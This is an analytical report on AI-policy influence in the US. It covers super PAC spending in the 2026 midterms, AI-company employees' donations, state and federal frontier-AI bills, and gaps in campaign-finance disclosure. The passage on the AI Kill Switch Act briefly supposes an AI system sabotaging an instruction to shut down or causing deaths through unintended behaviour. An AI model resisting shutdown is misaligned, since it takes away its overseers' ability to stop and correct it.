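The primary of Representative Valerie Foushee of North Carolina may be the clearest case in which Public First's money could have made the difference. The network spent $1.6 million on her race against a progressive challenger. Bloomberg calls her victory narrow, but Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026) write in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that she "sailed" through. If Bloomberg is right, a modest effect on the vote would have been enough to change the result.

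Guardrails Alliance had an unusual success in California. It spent more than $1 million against Representative Jimmy Gomez and $300,000 to support Angela Gonzalez-Torres, who beat him. Both are Democrats, so the national swing between the parties doesn't explain the result, though voters may have had many other reasons to replace him. The group also opposed Flint, whose defeat fits the national swing.

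### How to measure an effect

A network could measure the effect of its spending by randomly choosing which races to fund from a list of suitable ones. For example, it could list 40 open primaries, each with an acceptable candidate whose prospects are uncertain, and spend money in 20 of them. It could then compare the results in the two groups, although with 40 races it could detect only a large effect. If the acceptable candidates won 14 of the 20 funded races and 10 of the 20 unfunded ones, luck could easily explain the difference.

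A super PAC could randomise more cheaply within a district by sending leaflets to some neighbourhoods and not others, then comparing the vote in each. This wouldn't measure the effect of television advertising, which reaches every neighbourhood, but it would give a much more precise estimate of the leaflets' effect.

Without an experiment, researchers can still compare similar races. In *Election results*, White separates competitive races from those where forecasters already favoured one side. It would be better to compare each candidate's result with a forecast made before the first advertisement appeared. Even that comparison could mislead, because a well-informed super PAC might choose races using information that forecasters lack.

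None of these methods would detect intimidation. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project says Leading the Future wanted to scare lawmakers into keeping quiet about AI safety. If it succeeded, the effect would be bills that legislators never introduced, even in districts where the group spent nothing. There is some evidence against such an effect, since dozens of Democrats won in November after campaigning against the technology industry.

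### Winners who departed from the donors' line

Even when spending wins an election, donors may not get the policy they want. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, now governor-elect of Florida. He later came out in favour of state AI regulation, which Leading the Future's funders oppose. Public First, an opposing network, also ran advertisements for Donalds, praising his apparent opposition to federal preemption.

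Representative Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat, was one of Leading the Future's main beneficiaries, with $1.1 million in support. After the election he called for "federal guardrails" and said that AI "could also destroy our kids". His tone is far from the industry's usual one, but his call for federal rules is compatible with the network's official aim of a national framework. Whether he and the network disagree on policy depends on how strict he wants the rules to be and whether he would let states go further.

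Jay Obernolte is another ambiguous case. Leading the Future backed him in his June primary, and seven weeks later he introduced the FRONTIER Act. Many groups that favor light regulation dislike the bill's audits but want its limits on state laws.

Other candidates took positions closer to those of the groups that backed them. Representative Jimmy Panetta, a California Democrat on whom Think Big spent nearly $600,000, stressed American innovation and competitiveness. Foushee promised transparency and accountability rules. Neither statement is evidence that the money influenced the candidate, since both networks look for candidates who already agree with them.

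A super PAC has little leverage over the candidates it helps. It can't bargain with them over how it spends its money, because the law forbids coordination, and they can't return the advertising it buys. Its main power is the threat to spend against them in the next election. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden who now works for a progressive advocacy group, thinks members of Congress will be far more afraid of angering voters on AI than of an industry super PAC. That would explain Donalds's choice.

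### Employees' donations

Employees of AI companies also give hard money directly to campaigns. Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms* reports that Anthropic employees had made 302 donations worth more than $880,000 by the end of March 2026. They gave an average of over $12,500 each, which implies about 70 donors. OpenAI employees had made 162 donations worth more than $300,000, and many of the largest OpenAI donors seem to work on safety.

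An individual may give a candidate up to $3,500 for the primary and another $3,500 for the general election, so a donor who wants to give more has to support more candidates. Anthropic's most generous employee gave over $146,000 in total. The company's employees gave Bores $186,000, which required at least 27 donors, and gave Wiener more than $110,000. In April, Anthropic also set up a corporate PAC, AnthroPAC, which had raised $119,019 from employees before choosing any candidates to support.

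These sums are far smaller than the super PACs' millions, but a campaign can spend hard money on whatever it needs, including staff and local organising, while a super PAC has to guess what would help. Brendan Steinhauser, the strategist who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, told Transformer that candidates want their own campaigns fully funded first and outside help second. An outside group's clumsy advertisement can also hurt the candidate it supports.

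Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, argues that these donations may prove more durable than super PAC spending. There is little evidence so far. Public First also backed the employees' two favourite candidates, and one won while the other lost, so nobody can separate the effect of the donations from that of other factors.

### Does a donation open doors?

The best evidence on what donors get from members of Congress comes from a field experiment. For *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (2016), Joshua Kalla and David Broockman worked with an advocacy group that asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its members. The attendees all lived in the congressional district and had donated to political campaigns. The group told some randomly chosen offices that the attendees were campaign donors, and told the others only that they were constituents.

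When an office believed the visitors were ordinary constituents, 2.4% of requests led to a meeting with the member of Congress or the chief of staff. When it knew they were donors, 12.5% did. If meetings with other senior staff are also counted, donors got a meeting three to four times as often. The number of meetings was small, so the true ratio could be noticeably higher or lower.

The experiment most closely resembles employees giving hard money to their own representatives. Many Anthropic employees live in or near San Francisco, which Wiener will represent, and his office will probably know who gave the maximum. The experiment is weaker evidence about a super PAC with millions of dollars. Such a group would probably get meetings at least as easily as an ordinary donor, but Kalla and Broockman didn't test this. They also measured only access, which is the lowest level of influence and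 may not change what a legislator does.

If Leading the Future wants access to members of Congress, it makes sense to support candidates in safe seats, because they are the most likely to win and the group doesn't need to change the result. Americans for Financial Reform, an advocacy group critical of the industry, notes that Fairshake also often supported likely winners. In that case, an 85% win rate is a fair measure of how many future members Leading the Future has helped, but not of how many won because of its help.

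Access is especially valuable to anyone trying to stop a law, because 41 senators are usually enough to block one. Jesse Hunt, Leading the Future's spokesman, said after the election that AI regulation can't pass without 60 votes in the Senate. The national framework his side wants, which would override state laws, would also need 60 votes.

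## How advocates help write, block and trade over bills

Whoever wins an election, a small group with a good lawyer can help decide what goes into an AI law. It can write the bill itself, as ControlAI did for Alex Sobel's bill in the UK, and then look for a legislator to introduce it. It can also testify at hearings, ask its allies to write to undecided members and fight amendments that would weaken the bill. Eventually it will probably have to give up one provision to save another. Opponents use the same methods to block or narrow a bill.

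### From SB 1047 to the RAISE Act

Part of this work is public in California, where an organisation can formally sponsor a bill and the legislature names sponsors in its published analyses. Sponsorship usually means that the organisation suggested the idea, helped draft the bill and organises support for it. SB 1047, the frontier-model bill that State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, had three sponsors: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice (now Encode AI) and the advocacy arm of the Economic Security Project, a group concerned mainly with incomes and corporate power. Jaan Tallinn's fund supports the first two.

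The bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and over $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, hire an outside auditor every year and keep the ability to shut a model down completely. They could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI and Meta opposed the bill, while Anthropic asked for changes. In August 2024 Wiener accepted some of Anthropic's suggestions. He dropped a proposed state agency for frontier models and the criminal penalties for false safety filings, and he limited the attorney general's power to sue before a model had caused any harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill anyway that September, objecting that it selected models by size and cost rather than by how risky their use was.

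Wiener tried again in 2025 with SB 53. Encode and the Economic Security Project's California group were sponsors again, and the Secure AI Project replaced the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. The new bill kept published safety plans, incident reports and whistleblower protections. It left out the shutdown requirement and the ban on releasing dangerous models, and legislators removed its audit requirement shortly before the final vote. It capped fines at $1 million per violation. Anthropic endorsed the bill, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after his veto.

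New York's bill records don't name outside sponsors in this way, which makes it harder to see which groups helped Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes with the RAISE Act. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that the legislature amend it. The amendments removed the ban, cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million, and replaced much of the text with wording from SB 53.

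The provisions that survived in both states mostly covered what the largest developers were already doing voluntarily. Bullock (2026) points out in *Congress Should Do Something* that, as a result, Elon Musk's company xAI complies with SB 53 by publishing a bare-bones safety plan in general terms, and that California has no realistic way to demand a better one.

Some of the lost provisions have since returned. In 2026 Illinois passed a frontier-model law with audits. In September Newsom signed two bills that direct a state agency to designate organisations that can assess frontier models and to set up a register of AI auditors, LaCasse reports in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. Neither bill requires the off switch that was in SB 1047.

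### Utah's HB 286

In Utah, Republican state representative Doug Fiefia proposed HB 286, a bill very similar to SB 53. It applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and put the heaviest duties on developers earning at least $500 million a year. Those developers would have had to publish a safety plan and report incidents within 15 days. If they ran a popular chatbot that children were likely to use, they would also have had to publish a child-protection plan. Whistleblowers could have sued over retaliation.

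The bill cleared a House committee without dissent. On 12 February 2026 the White House wrote to the state Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286 and considered it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill then died in the Senate. Fiefia told a panel in December that he had withdrawn it and would bring it back in the coming session, as Keith reports.

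The letter probably killed the bill, since a Republican legislature has good reason to avoid a fight with a Republican White House, though some senators may have had their own doubts. HB 286 and SB 53 were so similar that differences in their text don't explain why the first failed and the second passed. The bill did not hurt Fiefia much with Republican voters, who gave him 69.5% of the vote in a June primary against a sitting state senator.

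### The 99 to 1 vote

Safety advocates had their biggest success in Congress when they helped stop a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. The House narrowly passed the moratorium in May 2025 as part of a large tax and spending bill. The moratorium's supporters put it there because such bills need only a simple majority in the Senate, where most other bills need 60 votes.

Forty state attorneys general from both parties wrote to Congress against the moratorium, and 17 Republican governors did the same in late June. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, agreed with Ted Cruz, who chaired the Commerce Committee, on a five-year version, then abandoned the deal. Blackburn and the Democrat Maria Cantwell proposed the amendment that removed the moratorium on 1 July.

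The margin overstates the opposition to the moratorium, because Cruz himself voted to strip it once it was clearly going to lose. Leicht describes the alliance behind the result as "almost impossibly broad", including child-safety groups, unions and right-wing populists as well as safety advocates. With so many opponents, the vote might well have gone the same way without the safety groups.

A second attempt to block state AI laws, in the annual defence bill, also failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). President Trump then signed an executive order in December 2025 creating a Justice Department task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws. xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's AI Act, and Broadband Breakfast reports that the state replaced the law before any court had ruled.

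### Trading audits for state laws

Representative Jay Obernolte had supported the moratorium. Bullock writes that Obernolte spent months looking for a Democrat to join him on a bill that would override state AI laws before he persuaded Lori Trahan. She said the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model, announced in April 2026, had moved her to act. Their 269-page draft, the Great American AI Act, came out on 4 June.

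The draft was an explicit trade. Safety advocates would get federal rules on transparency, incident reporting and audits, plus $100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing office. In return, industry would get a three-year ban on state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. The draft had a Republican author, but some of its transparency provisions come almost word for word from SB 53, the California bill that Encode and its partners had sponsored.

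Bullock, who calls himself "an AI safety guy", thought the federal half of the bargain was very valuable. Illinois lets a developer choose and pay its own auditor under vague standards, which rewards lenient auditors. Under the draft, the Commerce Department could license auditors, write conflict-of-interest rules and set a minimum quality for safety plans. But no existing law that overrides state law uses the draft's phrase "specifically regulating", so nobody could say how much state law the courts would strike down. He judged the draft harmful on balance as written. He predicted that most of the safety community would support the bill or stay neutral if it overrode only the state laws that its federal rules would replace.

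The main safety groups in Washington were much blunter. Brad Carson, who runs Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and co-founded the election network Public First, called overriding state laws a "generational mistake". ARI had started running ads against the idea in Trahan's home state days before she published the draft, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Leicht, who liked the draft, complains that the ads ignored its safety provisions and that one ended with a candlelight vigil for dead children.

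Other opponents had more votes. Representative Ted Lieu and the other co-chairs of a House Democratic commission on AI said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue", as Hendrix (2026) reports in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the three-year freeze. The software industry's trade associations supported the draft.

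Obernolte and Trahan spent seven weeks on comments and then introduced part of the draft as the FRONTIER Act. Trahan published an outline of further changes on 19 November. The terms moved like this:

| | June draft | July bill | November outline |
|---|---|---|---|
| State laws it would override | Any law "specifically regulating the development" of AI models | New duties on developers in catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reporting | Only laws less protective than the federal one |
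| Duration | Three years | No end date | No full text yet |
| Main federal rules | Safety plans, incident reports, audits every six months | Safety plans, incident reports, yearly audits, continuous outside assessment of the very largest developers | The same, with wider incident reporting and new rules on AI that helps build its successors |

The July version came close to the deal Bullock had described. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law as the statutes the bill targets. Bullock had also wanted stronger federal powers, and the July bill would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model for 45 days on a preliminary finding of imminent catastrophic risk, or for 90 days after a full finding. Nathan Calvin of Encode called the new bill "meaningfully better".

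Industry also gained, because the suspension power would be the only way for any federal body to restrict a frontier model on those grounds, and the developer could challenge an order in court. In June the administration had used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw public access to a model, with no such process.

ARI still objected, in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, that the bill would override state laws immediately, even though a market of qualified auditors would take years to develop. The override had also become permanent. Developers would decide for themselves whether a risky model's benefits justified releasing it, and whistleblowers would have no channel for reporting violations. These specific complaints about the text are harder to dismiss than the advertisements. The whistleblower section may be missing only because the sponsors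 split the draft into 11 bills for different committees.

Leicht had described the safety groups' strategy as a bet that the deal would keep improving. The bill's terms did improve for them twice in less than six months. But no version has become law, and the November changes may have lost the bill the support of its Republican author. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December. By early December he still had not accepted Trahan's changes, and she was considering going ahead without him. Bills lapse if Congress hasn't passed them when its term ends in January, so she would have to reintroduce it.

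### Bills that followed the summer's events

Lieu and the Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. The bill would apply to AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop and earn at least $500 million a year. Their operators would have to be able to slow, restrict or shut them down. The Homeland Security secretary could order them to do so if, for example, a system sabotaged an instruction to shut down, or if its unintended behaviour caused at least ten deaths. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) explains that the company would carry out the order itself and that the order must be proportionate to the danger. Ignoring an order could cost the company $20 million a day.

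Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, doubts that the government could use this power quickly enough to stop an attack. He also told the libertarian magazine Reason that he expects companies to meet the legal minimum and then stop competing on safety (*'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, 2026). The Hugging Face case supports his first point. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity six days after the intrusion had ended, so a government order would have come too late. The power would be more useful against a model that kept causing trouble for weeks. His second objection is weaker here, because being able to turn a model off is a fairly specific requirement.

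In the Senate, Cruz, the majority leader John Thune and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating their own bill. LaCasse, citing Semafor, writes that Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic largely motivated it. But WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) calls the bill "revived", so the idea probably predates the resignation. OpenAI was also emailing congressional offices that week to ask for safety legislation.

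The senators discussed a "duty of care", under which developers would have to take reasonable steps to prevent catastrophe. The commerce secretary could demand proof and send government auditors, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). They were also considering a power to block unsafe models, subject to challenge in federal court, and a ban on states enforcing their own laws on some of the same risks.

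Cantwell, the Commerce Committee's senior Democrat, had concerns about the bill, and Trump suggested that he wouldn't sign new AI rules. By 29 September the talks had stalled. Cruz said a committee vote would have to wait until after the election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). In November he talked about finding common ground in the next Congress (Associated Press, via WFTV, *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*).

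That month Moran and the Democrats George Whitesides and Don Beyer launched the House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. Its members plan to help write bills. Lau and colleagues report that they also want to use their contacts in industry, government and the intelligence agencies to work out quickly what went wrong after an AI incident and advise Congress on how to respond. The caucus will give both the advocates who study such incidents and the companies that caused them an obvious place to take their findings.

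### How much did the advocates cause?

It helps to look at what changed, when, and what had happened just before:

| Change | Date | What came before it |
|---|---|---|
| Senate removes the moratorium | 1 July 2025 | Objections from governors, attorneys general and a broad alliance |
| Trahan joins Obernolte's effort | By June 2026 | Anthropic announces Mythos in April |
| Bill would override fewer state laws | July 2026 | Seven weeks of comments and pressure |
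| AI Kill Switch Act | 23 July 2026 | OpenAI discloses the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July |
| Senate talks become serious | September 2026 | Coxon's resignation |
| Trahan proposes floor preemption | 19 November 2026 | Democrats win both chambers on 3 November |

Public opinion is the most popular rival explanation. An Annenberg survey early in 2026 found that 65% of Americans, including 53% of Republicans, thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, according to Hendrix. In September an AP-NORC poll found that 64% thought AI was developing too fast. Such majorities make it safer for legislators to support a bill, but they can't explain why one bill appeared in July and another in September, because people had been uneasy about AI for much longer. Voters also don't have opinions on who should license auditors. AI did become much more important to voters in September, which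 fits the timing of the Senate talks, but Trahan and Obernolte had already introduced their bill by then.

Data centre protests explain even less of the legislation. The largest day of protest was 18 July, just before the FRONTIER Act appeared, but the bill's summary doesn't mention data centres, electricity prices or water. The protests may have mattered more in the elections.

AI incidents explain the timing of these bills much better than advocacy does. Trahan credits Mythos and Lieu cited the break-in, and advocacy groups caused neither event. The FRONTIER Act is a partial exception. ARI says the bill was released on a Tuesday, which was 21 July, the same day OpenAI disclosed the break-in, so the sponsors must have written most of the text before the public knew about it. The incident helped them promote the bill. Lieu's bill was probably also in preparation already, since two days is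 very little time to write such detailed rules, and he cited Anthropic's models as another reason for it. Its central idea had appeared in SB 1047 two years earlier.

State officials had their own reasons to fight preemption, whatever they thought about catastrophic risk. Attorneys general don't want to lose the power to enforce state law, and legislators don't want Congress to override their bills. Their opposition is probably the best explanation for the moratorium's defeat, because Republican senators had far more reason to listen to Republican governors than to AI safety groups.

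The election is the most likely reason Trahan moved to floor preemption in November. Unions and consumer groups had been asking for a federal floor since June, and she adopted it 16 days after her party won the House, when she no longer needed Obernolte's support to pass a bill there. Even so, the advocates had made sure a worked-out alternative was available when her position changed.

Advocates' influence is clearest in the wording of bills. Encode and its partners sponsored SB 53, and parts of it are now in a federal bill. The July changes also look more like the safety groups' terms than the unions', because they narrowed the override to state laws on catastrophic risk without turning it into a floor that states could exceed. This evidence is not conclusive, because other groups also asked for a narrower override, and the federal bill's sponsors could have copied SB 53 simply because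 it had already passed. Trahan and Obernolte could settle much of this by publishing the comments they received on the draft, so that anyone could check which of the July changes first appeared in a letter.

Nat Purser works for the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants mandatory audits. She is more hopeful about a federal law than she was a year ago, and credits public engagement and the new state laws (Associated Press, in WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms*). Safety groups sponsored at least one of those laws, so they may have influenced Congress partly through the states.

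### Why blocking is easier than passing

A federal bill normally has to get through a House committee, the House floor, a Senate committee and the Senate floor, and then the president has to sign it. Suppose, for illustration, that it has a 70% chance at each of these five steps, which gives it an overall chance of about 17%. An opponent who halves the chance at any one step cuts the overall chance to about 8%, while a supporter who makes one step certain raises it only to 24%. In practice, a bill that does well at one step often does well at the next, but opponents still have an advantage.

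CCIA, a technology trade association, counted 1,134 AI bills introduced in state legislatures in 2025 and 131 enacted, or about 12%, according to Broadband Breakfast. Many of the rest probably lapsed without any lobbying because legislators never took them up. But a governor vetoed SB 1047 after both chambers had passed it, and HB 286 failed after one letter.

Even friendly legislators can obstruct action on AI. If Obernolte and Trahan had filed their draft as a single bill, it could have gone to as many as eight House committees. When Democrats discussed a special panel on AI in November, some of their own incoming committee leaders lobbied against it to protect their jurisdictions. Democrats will have 56 senators, four short of the 60 they usually need to pass a bill and well short of the two-thirds majority required to override a veto.

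Opponents of a bill also don't have to agree on an alternative. Unions, child-safety groups and people worried about extinction could all reject the moratorium, but a coalition that wants to pass a law has to choose one text, which exposes its members' disagreements. Leicht thinks this is why the alliance that won in 2025 couldn't bargain over the Great American AI Act.

But it is harder to credit any one group with blocking a bill. If governors, unions and safety groups each apply enough pressure to stop a bill on their own, it would have failed even if one of them had stayed out. A group that can show its own wording in a statute has better evidence of influence than one that joined a winning coalition of hundreds.

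Blocking bills also favours those who are content with current law. If Congress does nothing, SB 53 and the RAISE Act remain law, which safety groups prefer to a broad federal override. Companies can accept those laws too, since they are fairly mild, and may prefer them to a federal minimum standard that adds audits and still lets states go further. If each side prefers no federal law to the other side's version, both can probably get that second choice by blocking.

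## What disclosure laws reveal and what they leave hidden

The United States has no single register of who is trying to influence AI policy. Anyone who wants to know has to combine election reports at the FEC, tax returns that nonprofits send to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), lobbying reports filed with Congress, and the Justice Department's register of foreign agents. Congress wrote these laws for different purposes, so a reader can easily follow money through one set of records and then be unable to trace it in the next.

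### The American rules

| Record | Who files, and above what amount | How soon | What it shows | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Super PAC reports (FEC) | Committees that raise or spend over $1,000 a year on federal elections; they name donors who give over $200 | Monthly or quarterly, with extra reports around elections | Donors' names, employers, dates and amounts; payments to suppliers | The people behind a donor that is itself an organisation |
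| Spending notices (FEC) | Anyone who independently spends $10,000 on a federal race, or $1,000 in its last 20 days | 48 hours, or 24 hours in the last 20 days | Payee, purpose, candidate and amount | Usually, where the money came from |
| Form 990 (IRS) | Most tax-exempt groups; the full form starts at $200,000 of income or $500,000 of assets | Four and a half months after the financial year, or ten and a half with an extension | Income, spending, top salaries, largest contractors, grants | Donors' names, except for private foundations |
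| Lobbying Disclosure Act reports | Employers that spend over $16,000 a quarter on in-house lobbying; firms that a client pays over $3,500 a quarter | 45 days to register, then 20 days after each quarter | Total cost, lobbyists' names, bills and issues, chamber or agency contacted | Which legislators they met, what they asked for, who funds the client |
| Foreign Agents Registration Act filings | Anyone doing political or publicity work at the request or direction of a foreign person or body; no minimum | 10 days, then every six months | Contracts, payments, contacts, materials | Foreign money that comes without direction |

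The smallest nonprofits disclose almost nothing. A group with income under $50,000 has to send the IRS only an electronic postcard, according to the *Building America S Future* page in ProPublica's database of nonprofit tax returns.

### Election spending appears before the donors do

Election spending is the easiest kind to see quickly. On 22 April 2026, Jobs and Democracy PAC, the Democratic committee in the Public First network, spent $75,720 on digital advertising for Brian Poindexter, a congressional candidate in Ohio. Two days later, the FEC had a notice listing the supplier and the costs, $18,000 for production and $57,720 for the digital buy.

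Donors' names take longer to become public. Public First's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) covers April to June, and the committee filed it on 15 July. It lists eight people who together gave $3,409,900, all but $250 of the quarter's income, and gives each donor's employer, job and date of donation.

Four of the eight were the Anthropic employees who gave between 8 and 11 June, shortly before Alex Bores's primary. On 12 June the committee transferred $2 million to Jobs and Democracy PAC, according to Transformer's tracker. New Yorkers could look up the cost of that PAC's advertisements for Bores almost as soon as they ran, but the report naming those donors came out 22 days after the primary.

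An extra report before the primary wouldn't have helped, because such reports only cover the period up to 20 days before the election. The pre-primary report that the network's Republican committee filed with the FEC in June covers activity through 3 June, five days before the first of the four donations.

Campaign Legal Center's *“Pop-up” Super PACs Game the System to Leave Voters in the Dark* describes committees that exploit this gap by forming shortly before an election and timing their activity so that voters can't find out who is paying. The last regular report before the November 2026 election covered donations up to 14 October, and the next was due on 3 December. A committee that raised all its money in late October could spend it without naming a donor until a month after the election.

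Reports filed on time can still have gaps. Transformer's tracker shows that Greg and Anna Brockman each gave $12.5 million to Leading the Future. It also shows that the group listed OpenAI as Greg's employer but, for Anna's employer, said only that it had requested the information. Someone adding up donations by employer would therefore count only half of the couple's $25 million under OpenAI.

### What a tax return can and can't show

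A Form 990 shows more about where a nonprofit's money went than where it came from. American Resolve, a 501(c)(4), runs a technology project called Digital First. In 2022 it received $505,000 and spent $266,405. About three-quarters of that spending, $200,405, went to the consulting firm Targeted Victory, according to Transformer's *The tech non-profit sending most of its money to the consultancy*. A vice president of the firm had set up American Resolve. The return let a journalist discover the nonprofit's close relationship with its main contractor, but it did not name the donors who gave the $505,000.

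Charities report large donors' names to the IRS, which removes them from the public copy. Since 2020, most other nonprofits, including 501(c)(4)s, haven't had to give the IRS those names. Private foundations are the main exception because they must make public both their large donors' names and their grants. An outsider can therefore trace a foundation's grant much more easily than a gift from the foundation's donor directly to a 501(c)(4).

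The returns also come out late. If a group reports by calendar year and gets an extension, a donation it received in January 2026 might not appear, even as part of a total, until November 2027, a year after the midterms.

### Lobbyists and foreign agents

The Lobbying Disclosure Act counts a person as a lobbyist only if they make more than one lobbying contact for a client and, over a three-month period, spend at least 20% of their work time for that client on lobbying. Spending an afternoon with six worried members of Congress would not by itself make Nate Soares a lobbyist. An AI company's chief executive who spent a few days a year on Capitol Hill wouldn't meet the test either.

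Registered lobbyists have to disclose the issues they lobby on but not what they say. When OpenAI emailed congressional offices in September to ask for safety legislation, its next quarterly report had to name the issue and the chambers it had contacted, but didn't have to list the offices or include the emails. The Center for AI Policy likewise didn't have to report which offices its staff had visited in more than 400 meetings. The law also generally doesn't cover advertising that asks the public to contact legislators.

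Whether the Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA) applies depends on who is giving directions. An American group that accepts a grant from Jaan Tallinn, who is Estonian, becomes a foreign agent only if it acts at his request or under his direction or control. General support doesn't meet that test. Likewise, an AI company doesn't become a foreign agent when a foreign investor buys its shares.

The Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA) register is of limited use for checking the claim that Tallinn directs the groups he funds. Each group decides whether it has to register, and one that was hiding instructions would be unlikely to disclose them. ControlAI, which began in Britain, could usually avoid registering under FARA even for work it directs in Washington, because Congress exempts lobbyists for foreign private organisations if they register under the Lobbying Disclosure Act and no foreign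 government or political party is the main beneficiary.

### The $5.5 million calculation

The best example of a gap between two sets of disclosure rules comes from the safety side. Public First Action, which doesn't name its donors, gives money to three super PACs. The super PACs list Public First Action as the donor in their reports, so the reports don't show who originally gave the money.

In April 2026, Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* calculated how much of this money had no named source. The article criticised a group on the same side of the debate as Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving.

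The dated transfers in Citation Needed's tracker reproduce the figure:

| Date | From Public First Action to the super PACs |
|---|---|
| 24 December 2025 | $50,000 |
| 17 February 2026 | $1,000,000 |
| 23 February 2026 | $1,500,000 |
| 24 February 2026 | $3,000,000 |
| Total by the end of March | $5,550,000 |

Public First Action's only publicly known donor was Anthropic, which gave $20 million that could not be used for federal elections. If the group respected that restriction, all of the $5.55 million came from other donors, whom nobody outside the group could identify. The calculation doesn't show how many there were.

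The sum has more than quadrupled since. By 30 September the transfers looked like this, according to Transformer's tracker and Transformer's *Defending Our Values PAC*:

| Super PAC | Received from Public First Action | Raised from all sources outside the three PACs | Share from Public First Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs and Democracy PAC | $15.4 million | $16.7 million | 92% |
| Defending Our Values PAC | $7.9 million | $8.1 million | 98% |
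| Public First | $1.0 million | $4.9 million | 20% |
| All three | $24.3 million | $29.7 million | 82% |

The third column leaves out about $4.35 million that Public First passed to the other two committees, because counting it twice would make the network look richer and more open than it is. In *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, an investigation for the research group Bellingcat, Koltai (2026) found the same three transfers from the nonprofit in FEC filings.

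About four-fifths of the money that entered these super PACs therefore has no named original donor. The committee that does not buy advertisements discloses the most about where its money comes from, while the two that do rely almost entirely on the nonprofit for money from outside the network.

The group's fundraising totals suggest that it could have paid for the transfers without using Anthropic's money. Of the $80 million it says it had raised by the end of June, at least $60 million came from other donors, well over twice the $24.3 million it transferred. But nobody outside the group can check the $80 million figure, because no law requires the group to report it so soon.

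The records are easy to misread. Transformer's tracker lists the nonprofit Public First Action under two slightly different names, so anyone who reads only the first line for Jobs and Democracy PAC will miss $2.65 million. Citation Needed describes the super PACs as chiefly funded by Anthropic, but that can't be right if the restriction held. Scripps News called Public First Action itself a super PAC, but if it were one, its donors would be public.

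Public First Action declined to discuss its donors with Transformer. Michael Cohen, an AI researcher at Berkeley, gave $500,000 directly to one of the super PACs, so he appears in its report. He said the use of a nonprofit "seems pretty standard". It is standard and generally legal, though a donor may not use a nonprofit to disguise a donation to a particular super PAC. The nonprofit must decide for itself to pass on some of its general funds.

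A nonprofit can disclose less about its donors by funding election advertisements through a super PAC than by buying them itself. A nonprofit that buys the advertisements must name the donors who gave for that purpose, and Campaign Legal Center (2021) accused a group called Big Tent Project of illegally failing to do so. If the nonprofit instead gives general funds to a super PAC that buys the same advertisements, the public usually sees only the nonprofit's name.

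### What an earmark guarantees

An earmark controls one donor's dollars but not everyone else's, and the difference can be large.

Suppose a 501(c)(4) has $30 million and plans to spend $20 million on public education and $10 million on elections. A company then gives it $20 million for education only. The group can spend the gift as promised and shift money from its own education budget to elections. Even if it keeps election work below half of its total spending, it can now spend nearly $25 million on elections, more than double what it had planned. An auditor would still find that all of the company's money had paid for education.

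The earmark guarantees that Public First Action spends at least $20 million on something other than elections. This restricts the group if it would rather spend everything on campaigns, but makes little difference if it already wanted a large education programme. To find out which is true, an outsider would need the budget the group had planned before Anthropic's first donation.

Some education also looks a lot like campaigning. Public First Action ran an ad that said "New Jersey needs leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer" and asked viewers to call him in support of AI safeguards. Transformer notes that tax law doesn't necessarily treat this as political activity, since the ad didn't directly tell anyone how to vote. Whether Anthropic's money could have paid for it depends on the wording of the gift agreement, which the public hasn't seen.

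Anthropic's description of the restriction has also widened. In the spring its spokesperson mentioned only federal elections, but Anthropic's July announcement (2026) covers state and local ones too. The broader condition may have applied from the start, or Anthropic may have added it later.

### Leading the Future's donors and suppliers

According to Transformer, Leading the Future is more open than Public First Action about who donates to its super PACs. FEC reports list Leading the Future's four main donors.

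But readers can't tell from the names whom the donors represent. OpenAI says the Brockmans gave in a personal capacity, and the FEC form has no place to record whether a company's president is acting for the company. As a federal contractor, Perplexity may not make such gifts. A technically separate entity, Perplex AI, gave $100,000 instead, and a search of the reports for the exact name "Perplexity" could miss that gift.

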